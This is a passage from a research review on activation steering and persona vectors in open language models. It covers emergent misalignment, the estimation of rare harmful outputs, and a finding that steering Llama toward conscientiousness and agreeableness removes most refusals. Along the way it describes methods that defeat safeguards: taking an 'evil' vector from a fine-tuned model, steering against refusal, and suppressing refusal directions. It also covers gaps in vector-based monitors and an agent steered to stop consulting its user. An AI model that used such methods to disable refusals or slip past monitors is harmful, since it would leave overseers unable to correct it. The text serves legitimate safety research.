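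A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), looked at the features that had become less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most is normally strongest at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with almost no loss of coherence. But turning down features of this kind in the original model often caused little misalignment. As with prompts for agreeableness, raising and lowering a trait can have unequal effects.

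### Replications in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. They picked 126 candidate features whose descriptions suggested traits such as sarcasm, manipulation or caution. About a fifth of them caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The strongest in Qwen2.5-7B reached only 16%. Features chosen at random almost never had an effect, so the misalignment wasn't just a result of disturbing the models.

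The replication also shows why a forecast can't substitute for an intervention. How much fine-tuning had increased a feature's activity didn't predict how much misalignment steering with it caused. The amount of misalignment a feature could cause also didn't predict how well it could be used to fix a misaligned model. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment didn't consistently fix the misaligned models. Restoring a suppressed feature related to caution worked better in Qwen, where it reduced misalignment from 20.7% to 2.5% after training on bad medical advice.

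Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, took more care to separate persona from tone. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf combined these differences into a small set of directions, only 18% of which overlapped with directions for writing style.

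Removing those persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its responses to be misaligned. Both effects are very large, though they come from one model. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so a developer who wanted that behavior couldn't use the method.

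In the same paper, Nadaf calculated how much the first step of training would push the model towards a misaligned answer to each group of test questions. This predicted how far the model's preference for the misaligned answers had moved later in training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. That is about twice the highest typical correlation between human personality and misconduct.

The correlation is across questions within a single training run. A high correlation means that the first step shows which questions will be most affected, and Nadaf attributes most of it to some questions being easier to shift under any training. The first-step measure did not predict what the models wrote. It ranked insecure code as worse than the same code presented as educational material, but models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned responses 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0%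 for models trained on the educational version.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found weaker control in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They moved a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model into another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.8% of responses misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing a misaligned model's own direction roughly halved its misalignment. The direction's role also depended on the fine-tuning method. The persona direction seems to cause some emergent misalignment, but how much varies a lot between experiments.

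### Very rare responses

All these experiments measure averages, or behavior common enough to appear in a few hundred responses. Chen and Arditi, for example, scored hallucination from 200 responses. If a model does something terrible once in 10,000 responses, a test of that size has a 2% chance of catching it. At that rate, a service that gives a million responses a day would produce about 100 such responses among them.

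A small test can miss many harmful responses. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to get around their safeguards. When each model gave its single most predictable response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

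Some of those may be errors by the judge model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful response even if none had. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and the problem gets worse as the behavior gets rarer.

Generating 10,000 responses per question is expensive, so they use steering as a measuring tool. They steer a copy of the model towards the bad behavior, which makes the rare responses common enough to study. Then they correct for the steering by giving each response a weight:

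weight = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the steered model)

The estimated rate for the original model is the sum of the bad responses' weights divided by the total number of responses. Suppose 50 of 500 steered responses are sycophantic, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model than under the steered copy. Each then has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is (50 × 0.001)/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model's rate can't be estimated from the steered copy's 10% rate without these weights.

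For sycophancy and hallucination, the researchers steered with persona vectors and used 20 leading questions per trait, such as one about the habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. With the same number of responses, this method was always at least as accurate as ordinary sampling, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination. For harmful requests, they steered against refusal instead, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

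Stronger steering raises the average harm score, but it also produces responses that the original model would almost never write, which makes the estimate less reliable. To limit this, the researchers mix the predictions of the steered and original models, or let the steered model begin a response and the original finish it.

Steering can lower the average of a trait without making its worst expressions rarer. Suppose a model's trait scores follow a normal distribution and a response is dangerous if its score is in the top 1 in 10,000 before steering. If steering lowers every score by 0.3 standard deviations, dangerous responses become about 70% less common. But if it also makes the standard deviation 10% larger, they become about 30% more common than before steering.

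Real scores needn't follow a normal distribution. The worst responses might come from a separate mechanism that the steering doesn't affect, such as a reaction to a particular phrase in the request. Angell and colleagues found that wording can have a large effect. They estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful response when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked an ordinary rewording of the same question.

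Their estimates are for the original models, so they don't show whether steering away from sycophancy would make extreme sycophancy rarer. The same method could test this. Researchers would evaluate the model steered away from sycophancy, use a copy steered towards sycophancy to generate the rare responses, and compare the resulting estimate with the original model's.

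## Which traits respond to steering at all

Most persona vector experiments cover a few bad traits, such as sycophancy and hallucination. A developer who wants to make a model safer by strengthening good traits needs those traits to respond to steering too. Several studies have applied the same procedure to many traits, good and bad, to see which ones respond.

### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

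The broadest of these studies is *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, in which Zeng, Emami and Choi tried to extract persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They added each vector at increasing strengths while the model answered questions, and gpt-oss-20b scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. They then labeled each trait by its score without steering and its gain, which is the change in score at the greatest strength, averaged over the layers they tried:

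- **Natural:** the model scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the model scores below 70 and gains at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the model scores below 70 and gains no more than 10 points, or the researchers can't extract a usable vector.

The table shows how many traits got each label, in the order natural / steerable / intractable.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
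|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General, including the Big Five | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Primary school teachers | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| AI agents | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The cutoffs are arbitrary, but moving the one for gain to 5 or 15 points changes at most 10 labels per model.

Steering raised hyperbole scores the most in both models, by 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss. It raised hallucination scores by 39 points in Qwen and sycophancy scores by 33 in gpt-oss. Trustworthiness scores changed by 0.1 points in Qwen, and adding the empathy vector to gpt-oss lowered its empathy score by 8 points.

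The pattern is clearest in the therapist traits. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 as desirable. Six of those seven were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. Training has apparently made the desirable traits the default, so steering mostly adds traits that training discouraged.

Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with random ones, so part of any gain they measured could come from disturbing the model. They also measured gains only at the greatest steering strength, where a trait that responds well to moderate steering may already have faded.

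### Extracting "evil" from a model that refuses

The standard extraction method failed for the trait "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil responses, which left none to compare with the harmless ones.

They got around this with a public version of gpt-oss-20b that its developer had fine-tuned to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. This version did write evil responses. When the researchers added the evil vector from this version to the original model, the average evil score reached 62 at the most effective layer. The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most responses must have been either very evil or hardly evil. The remaining refusals began in the model's written reasoning, which returned to safety policy as it approached harmful content.

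"Intractable" therefore describes the extraction method more than the model. The model's refusal to play an evil character made the vector harder to find, but only partly protected the model once someone had found the vector elsewhere.

### Combining two traits

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B towards every pair of the 19 general traits, 171 pairs in all. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In 67, one stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points compared with steering towards it alone. In the other 40, both fell by more than 20 points.

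All 40 of these failures involved two steerable traits, such as evil and sarcasm. Some may have occurred because the combined steering was too strong rather than because the traits conflict. Adding two vectors of equal length at right angles moves the activations about 1.4 times as far as adding one, and the researchers tested pairs only at full strength.

In 26 of the 48 pairs of one natural and one steerable trait, both traits stayed strong. A strong default trait evidently doesn't prevent steering from adding another.

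### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can often get the same trait by asking for it in the prompt instead of steering. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two methods on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows average scores out of 100 for how well the responses showed the behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
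| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for a fifth kind, formatting habits, varied widely. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply facts. This is plausible, because a model needs no particular knowledge to seem extraverted but has to know about radium to imitate Marie Curie convincingly.

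Misalignment has been described as alarmingly easy to steer. The hallucination results support this, since steering raised the score over 60 points higher than prompting did. But steering's average advantage for misalignment was only two points, and it produced less psychopathy than prompting the same model did.

Steered responses were also much less coherent than prompted ones, averaging 49 out of 100 compared with about 88, and less relevant to the question, averaging 44 compared with about 80. The steering averages seem to include very strong steering, so moderate steering probably reduces coherence and relevance less. As steering strength increased, trait scores usually rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance only fell.

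Neither prompting nor steering has a clear advantage for personality traits. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found prompting more effective overall, but steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on two of their three measures of extraversion.

### Good traits near their ceiling

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait. The table shows how strongly responses expressed six of these ten tendencies, on a scale of 0 to 100.

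| Tendency | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already so dependable that steering could barely make it more so, but the careless vector changed its behavior greatly. Judge models from three companies gave nearly the same scores. Self-interest stayed low even at strength 2, so not every undesirable tendency is easy to add.

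The ceiling may be a limit of the test rather than of the model. A model can seem fully dependable on everyday questions and still fail in a difficult situation. Harm can also change when the trait score barely moves, as happened with preventative steering against hallucination in Llama.

Lack of room on the scale does not fully explain the asymmetry. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, steered five open models up and down on each Big Five trait and scored them from 1 to 5. Conscientiousness averaged 2.9 without steering, close to the middle of the scale, but steering raised it only to 3.6 and lowered it to 1.2. Extraversion started at 2.7 and moved easily in both directions, to 4.4 and 1.3.

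Some of the drop in conscientiousness may come from garbled text, which looks careless. Fluency fell from 4.5 to 3.5 when the researchers steered conscientiousness down. But this can't explain why conscientiousness rose so much less than extraversion when steered up from a similar starting point.

This asymmetry favors an attacker over a developer. Someone with access to a model's activations can often add a bad trait with one vector, while a developer who adds a good one may change very little. A large shift in a trait could prevent much of the harm, as in the earlier calculation for people, but only if steering can produce that shift. Subtracting a bad trait may be more promising if the model already shows enough of it.

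### Five traits in an AI agent

All nine agent traits in the audit by Zeng and colleagues, including autonomy, were natural in both models. But the audit asked models to describe what they would do, for example when another agent has stopped work shortly before a deadline. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, measured actions in a different model and found that autonomy could increase substantially.

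Yap tested Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on 50 tasks. The model had simulated tools for searching the web, running code, reading and writing files, and asking the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

To build the steering vectors, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that called for a high or low level of a trait and recorded the model's sparse autoencoder features at the end of each prompt. Yap then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the features, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The steering vector was the sum of the features' directions in the activations, each multiplied by that feature's weight in the probe.

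The autonomy vector worked best. At strength 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The share of tool calls that ran code rose from 0% to 48%. The effect on these other calls was largest at strength 3 (d = 1.04). At strength 5, the model stopped using tools.

Here d is a poor guide to which vector had the largest effect. The vector for eagerness to use tools raised calls other than questions to 4.00 per task, about twice as many as with the autonomy vector, but its d was only 0.39. A few tasks with very many calls probably inflated the standard deviation.

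Yap also steered towards persistence, deference and risk calibration, which here means willingness to take uncertain or unusual approaches. All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user for help. Yap concludes that they mainly affect a single tendency, which is to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

The scoring makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a run in which the model did nothing also counted. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had the largest effects on this autonomy score (d = 1.29 each), but they mostly suppressed tool calls. The evidence is better for the other three vectors, which made the model do more without asking.

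One of those three, the deference vector, moved the deference score in the wrong direction (d = −0.52). This may be because Yap's deference prompts were about following instructions literally and not challenging the user, which may make a model less likely to ask questions. A developer who used this vector to make an agent more cautious would have made it act on its own more often.

### Prediction without control

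Yap's vectors for tool eagerness and risk calibration came from the same layer and the same sparse autoencoder. On new prompts, their probes accounted for nearly the same share of the variation in the labels, with an R² of 0.792 for tool eagerness and 0.795 for risk calibration.

The tool vector increased tool use, but the risk calibration vector did not make the model act more boldly. At best, it left the number of tool calls other than questions unchanged, while the share of tasks with no tool calls rose from 38% to 70%. The direction predicted risk calibration but did not control it. Yap calls it "causally inert", which isn't quite right because adding it suppressed much of the model's activity.

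The R² also overstates how well the probe predicted behavior. As in the persona vector experiments with varied prompts, the probe only distinguished between two kinds of prompt. It didn't predict which runs would involve risky actions.

A direction can be good for detecting a concept and poor for steering towards it. Suppose two activations are each 1 higher, on average, in true statements than in false ones. The first varies a lot among statements of the same kind, with a variance of 4, and the second varies little, with a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best detector divides each difference by its variance:

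average difference = (1, 1)

best detector = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

The detector gives the first activation almost no weight because that activation is noisy. But the model may use both activations when it writes, in which case steering should change both.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three models, adjusting the strengths so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for detection. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, not personality traits, but persona vectors are also average differences, so they are a sensible choice for steering, though probably not the best for monitoring.

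Other simple measures don't predict steering well either. Across their 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.05 between how far apart a vector's two sets of examples were and how well steering worked. For medical questions that a model got wrong, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering.

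Measuring how directly a concept's representation feeds into the model's choice of words gives better predictions of whether steering will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across 24 groups of simple concepts in five models. If it also works for broad traits, a developer could use it to discard unpromising vectors.

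### Steering and the model's own mechanism

A vector that controls a behavior under steering may not be what produces that behavior without steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B by tracing the circuits (sets of connections between a model's components) that lead to and from each vector.

For refusal, they disabled the connections that contribute most to the activations' projection onto the refusal vector. The model's tendency to begin a refusal when it received a harmful request collapsed. They then restored only the projection, a single number for each token of the prompt, and left the other effects of the damage in place. This recovered 94% of the lost tendency, so refusal in this model seems to depend heavily on that one direction. Different ways of finding a refusal vector also lead to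 much the same circuits, according to Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*

Steering against the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, so the vector does affect the behavior. Another experiment replaced parts of one layer's activations in a model instructed to be sycophantic with those from a matching run under the opposite instruction. Replacing the projection onto the vector removed only 30% of the instruction's effect on the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything in the layer except the projection removed 49%, and replacing the whole layer removed 81%.

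A monitor that tracks only this vector could therefore miss much of the sycophancy that arises without steering. A broad trait like sycophancy may have several causes and a narrow behavior like refusal only one, but two examples from one model can't establish that.

The timing of steering also matters. Steering against sycophancy while the model processed the prompt closed 55% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. Steering while it wrote the response closed 21%, and doing both closed 75%. The two interventions used different vectors and layers, so timing may not explain the whole difference. But Yap tested the same autonomy vector both ways and found no significant effect when it was active only during writing. For some traits, steering that starts only when the model begins to write may be too late to change its behavior.

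## Refusals when a model is steered towards conscientiousness and agreeableness

*Persona Non Grata* found that activation steering towards both conscientiousness and agreeableness made one model, Llama-3.1-8B, refuse fewer harmful requests. If language models followed the same pattern as people, this steering should have increased refusals, because conscientious and agreeable people misbehave less at work than others do.

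The researchers wrote 25 personality profiles. Ten set a single Big Five trait high or low, ten combined several traits, and four imitated Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and a composite of the three. The last was a neutral assistant. They gave each profile to a model through a system prompt, through a system prompt with five harmless example conversations, or through activation steering. To steer towards several traits at once, they added the trait vectors together.

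The models then received about 380 harmful requests of eight kinds: medical, financial, hacking, misinformation, violence, privacy, discrimination and manipulation. Llama Guard 3, a classifier model, labeled the responses safe or unsafe. The full test covered four standard models. A shorter test, with ten profiles, covered two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

### Prompted personalities

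The table shows the unsafe-response rate, in percent, when the profile was only in the system prompt.

| Prompted profile | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4 | 19.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
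| Both high | 3.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |

The results of prompting mostly matched the human pattern. In all four models, the low end of each trait was more dangerous than the high end. The models' rankings of profiles by danger were also similar, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96.

But no model became safer than its neutral version when told to be both conscientious and agreeable. High agreeableness alone lowered the rate of unsafe responses on Gemma from 10.7% to 7.0%, and very slightly on Llama. As in the earlier prompting experiments, lowering a good trait made models much less safe, while raising it improved safety little or not at all. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the gap, because the neutral prompt describes a helpful AI assistant while the others describe a person.

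The "Calm Authority" profile combines high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Based on research in humans, it should be among the safest profiles. But it produced 14.7% unsafe responses on Llama and between 37% and 48% on the other three models. None of the three traits alone produced more than 20% unsafe responses on any model, so the traits don't explain the result, though something in the prompt's wording may.

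### The reversal on Llama-3.1-8B

Activation steering produced a very different ranking on Llama. The table shows unsafe-response rates, in percent, for selected profiles.

| Profile | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.8 | 81.8 |
| High openness | 10.5 | 81.0 |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4 | 77.2 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 72.3 |
| Dark Triad composite | 31.3 | 66.2 |
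| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 45.3 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| High neuroticism | 31.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 24 non-neutral profiles | 17.3 | 61.8 |

The conscientious and agreeable profile was among the safest when prompted but the most dangerous when steered, more unsafe than the Dark Triad composite. This reversal appeared for all eight kinds of request. Under steering, the model gave unsafe responses to 54% of the manipulation requests and to every violence request. When a user asked how to plagiarize without getting caught, the prompted model refused, while the steered model called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and gave advice.

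High openness did almost as much damage, although openness is only weakly related to misconduct in people. So the result isn't specific to traits that people consider virtuous.

The difference in strength between the steering and the prompt seems too small to explain the rise from 3.8% to 81.8%. The researchers had another model rate how strongly harmless responses expressed each profile, and chose the steering strength that came closest to the prompts on average. At that strength, which produced the 81.8% figure, the conscientious and agreeable profile was still off by 0.41 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

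I have more doubt about the judge.

Llama Guard may overstate the harm that steered models do. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered the same Llama model towards a "compliant" persona, and its refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. But 56.2% of its responses were incoherent or only partly harmful. Llama Guard labeled 41.9% of the responses unsafe, while a second judge labeled only 7.0% unsafe. In another condition, the figures were 98.1% and 0.8%.

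*Persona Non Grata* checked its judge, Llama Guard, on 1,500 responses. Llama Guard agreed with the majority of three automated judges 90.5% of the time, but it was one of the three. The paper also describes the unsafe responses from the conscientious and agreeable profile as coherent and on topic. The reversal is probably real, but it is safer to read the 81.8% as how often the model failed to refuse than as how often it gave useful help to a criminal.

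### Damage from the trait and damage from steering

The steered profiles averaged 61.8%, compared with 3.3% for the neutral prompt. Most of the increase therefore occurred with almost any profile, and the conscientious and agreeable profile was 20 points above the average. Steering itself may weaken refusals, whatever the trait.

The best control would be a random vector of the same length, but *Persona Non Grata* doesn't include one. Its neutral profile, which gave 3.8% unsafe responses in the steering test, can't replace it because that profile sets no trait high or low and so, by the paper's formula, adds nothing to the activations.

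The published rates allow a rough substitute. The vector for low conscientiousness is the vector for high conscientiousness with its sign reversed. If R(v) is the unsafe-response rate after adding v, and R(0) is the neutral rate, the effect splits into two parts:

shared part = [R(v) + R(−v)] / 2 − R(0)

directional part = [R(v) − R(−v)] / 2

The shared part is the rise that occurs whichever way the model moves along the trait. The directional part is how much the sign matters. For conscientiousness, the shared part is (77.2 + 29.5)/2 − 3.3, or 50 points, and the directional part is (77.2 − 29.5)/2, or 24 points. The same calculation for the other traits on Llama gives:

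| Vector | High | Low | Shared part | Directional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% | 50 | +24 |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% | 56 | +14 |
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% | 58 | +20 |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% | 52 | −7 |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% | 32 | −27 |
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | 81.8% | 73.0% | 74 | +4 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where steering towards a conscientious, agreeable character did nearly the same damage as steering towards a careless, hostile one. Another pair of exact opposites, "Calm Authority" and its reverse, gave 69.3% and 70.8%.

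The split probably overstates the shared part, because the neutral rate was already close to zero. A vector that strengthened refusals could lower the rate by at most 3.3 points, while its opposite could raise it by far more. Neuroticism may work this way. But this can't explain the conscientiousness result, because steering in either direction raised the rate by at least 26 points.

Even if much of the rise in harmful compliance is common to both steering directions, this doesn't prove that any disturbance to the model would have the same effect. The rise could have a separate cause in each direction. A careless, hostile character might help with a crime because it doesn't care about the consequences, while a cooperative one might help because the user asked. Ruling this out would require steering with random vectors.

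The steering direction seems to matter more when steering is weak. The researchers tested five profiles at five strengths. At the weakest strength, the average unsafe-response rate was only 11.3%, but the profiles ranked in nearly the reverse of their order under prompting (correlation −0.90). The conscientious and agreeable profile was at least as dangerous as the low-conscientiousness one at every strength. Five profiles are too few to establish a general ranking, but the results suggest that the trait vector itself contributes to the reversal.

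### Random and harmless directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random directions to each of two models and sent 100 harmful requests. Llama3-8B complied in 17% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 10%. Their judge counted garbled text as safe, so incoherent responses don't inflate these figures.

It is unclear how much random steering weakens refusals. The 2025 version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported compliance rates of 2% to 27%, depending on the model and request, but the abstract of the later conference version gives 1% to 13%. The effect also depends on steering strength. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied refusals to answer factual questions and found that three random directions had no effect at moderate strength, but one of them partly collapsed the refusals at a much greater strength.

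These results suggest that steering itself, regardless of the trait, can account for some of the damage on Llama, but probably not all 62%. The experiments differed in the version of Llama, the requests and the amount of steering, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't meaningfully estimate how much the trait contributed.

Steering for an innocent purpose can weaken refusals too. Korznikov and colleagues also steered with sparse autoencoder features, and the features that weakened refusals the most corresponded to harmless concepts. A feature that made the model comply with one harmful request often didn't work on others, which makes it hard to list the dangerous features in advance. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering Llama and Gemma models to follow instructions or to produce output in JSON, a data format, made them comply with harmful requests more often. The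 steering made the models less likely to begin a response with the words of a refusal.

The side effect can also improve safety. When Tang and colleagues used preventative steering against hallucination, most of the drop in unsafe responses came while the hallucination score was still above 96 out of 100.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found that steering raised the unsafe-response rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector. The largest changes came when the requests also contained text meant to get around the model's safeguards. Without such text, the rate usually moved by less than 15 points. By comparison, the rise of more than 70 points on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary harmful requests is unusually large.

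### Models that steering barely changed

The reversal did not appear in every model. The table shows unsafe-response rates in percent.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Steered average | Range across steered profiles | Conscientious and agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 61.8 | 8.7–81.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 10.8 | 9.5–11.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 9.4 | 1.3–44.5 | 23.5 |
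| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.5–5.2 | 1.5 |

On Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, every steered profile stayed close to the neutral rate. *Persona Non Grata* suggests that these models' safeguards are robust to steering. A simpler explanation is that the steering was too weak to have an effect. The paper matched steering strength to the prompts only on Llama, and activations are larger in some models than in others, so the same vector can have a large effect in one model and a negligible one in another. If the vectors didn't make Gemma more conscientious, its steady refusal rate isn't evidence of how conscientiousness affects refusals.

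Steering can make Qwen3.5-27B produce coherent harmful responses, as Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found using other vectors in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*.

The reversal was weaker in Qwen3.5-9B. The rate for the conscientious and agreeable profile rose from 7.5% when prompted to 23.5% when steered. The highest rate, 44.5%, came from the "Competitive Achiever" profile, which is conscientious, extraverted and disagreeable.

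The two reasoning models also differed. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, steering towards conscientiousness and agreeableness gave 60.0% unsafe responses, more than any other profile, compared with 25.6% for the Dark Triad composite. The neutral profile gave 28.8%, which the researchers attribute to the greater steering strength in this test. But a neutral profile has no trait vectors to strengthen, so this may just be how often the model fails to refuse without a personality. The other steered profiles averaged less than 28.8%, so most of them made the model no worse. In QwQ-32B, steered profiles gave about 9% unsafe responses, the same as the neutral one.

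### The refusal direction

The researchers explain the reversal geometrically. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the activations. Removing this direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones. Researchers compute it much as they compute a persona vector, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

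A trait vector can point partly against this direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the trait vector v and the refusal direction r:

cosine = (v · r) / (|v| |r|)

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosines were −0.16 for conscientiousness, −0.11 for agreeableness, −0.09 for openness, −0.03 for extraversion and +0.08 for neuroticism. Steering towards conscientiousness therefore pushes the activations slightly away from refusal, and steering towards neuroticism pushes them slightly towards refusal.

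This may be because the traits mean something different in an assistant than in a person. In a person, conscientiousness includes respect for rules. The profile's prompt describes someone organized, thorough and efficient, and a model with those qualities might mainly try harder to complete the task, even when the task is harmful. An agreeable model might cooperate with whoever is asking. The researchers found that the steered model became more helpful and thorough as it complied.

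The cosines predict the order of the single-trait results fairly well. Across the five high-trait profiles, their correlation with the unsafe-response rate is about −0.94, though five points are weak evidence. Li and colleagues found similar correlations for other steering vectors, between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of their six models and close to zero in the smallest.

### What the overlap leaves unexplained

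Only about 3% of the conscientiousness vector's squared length lies along the refusal direction, as given by the square of the cosine between them.

The account also predicts unsafe-response rates that are too low. Under it, steering Llama away from conscientiousness should push the model towards refusal and keep the rate at or below 3.3%, but the rate was 29.5%. Steering away from both conscientiousness and agreeableness should lower the rate further, but it was 73.0%.

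The results for Qwen3.5-9B also don't fit the account. Its trait vectors pointed towards or away from refusal in the same pattern as Llama's, so adding low neuroticism to the conscientious and agreeable profile should have weakened refusals further. Instead, the unsafe-response rate fell from 23.5% to 1.3%.

To test whether a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction causes its side effect on safety, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along that direction. The side effect typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. The overlap predicted the side effect almost perfectly but caused only a fraction of it.

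Steering towards a trait may change refusals even when the trait vector has little overlap with the standard refusal direction, because refusal involves more than one direction and the vector could affect several of the others. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found groups of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, that all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that the cosine similarity between their directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five dimensions did not fully capture refusal in general contexts on Llama-3.1-8B.

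Steering may also act after the model has represented a request as harmful. *Minionese* describes a 2025 finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can still represent a request as harmful when its refusal is suppressed. Zhong and Li found that their compliant persona vector had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with Llama's refusal direction, yet steering with it nearly eliminated refusals. They conclude that the persona affects whether the model expresses a refusal rather than whether it computes one.

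Removing the persona direction restored refusals to 96.8%, but this headline result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the direction at the same point where it was added largely just undoes the steering. Removing it slightly later is a better test, and this still restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. This comparison shows that the loss of refusals depends on the persona direction, but not what adding a random direction would have done.

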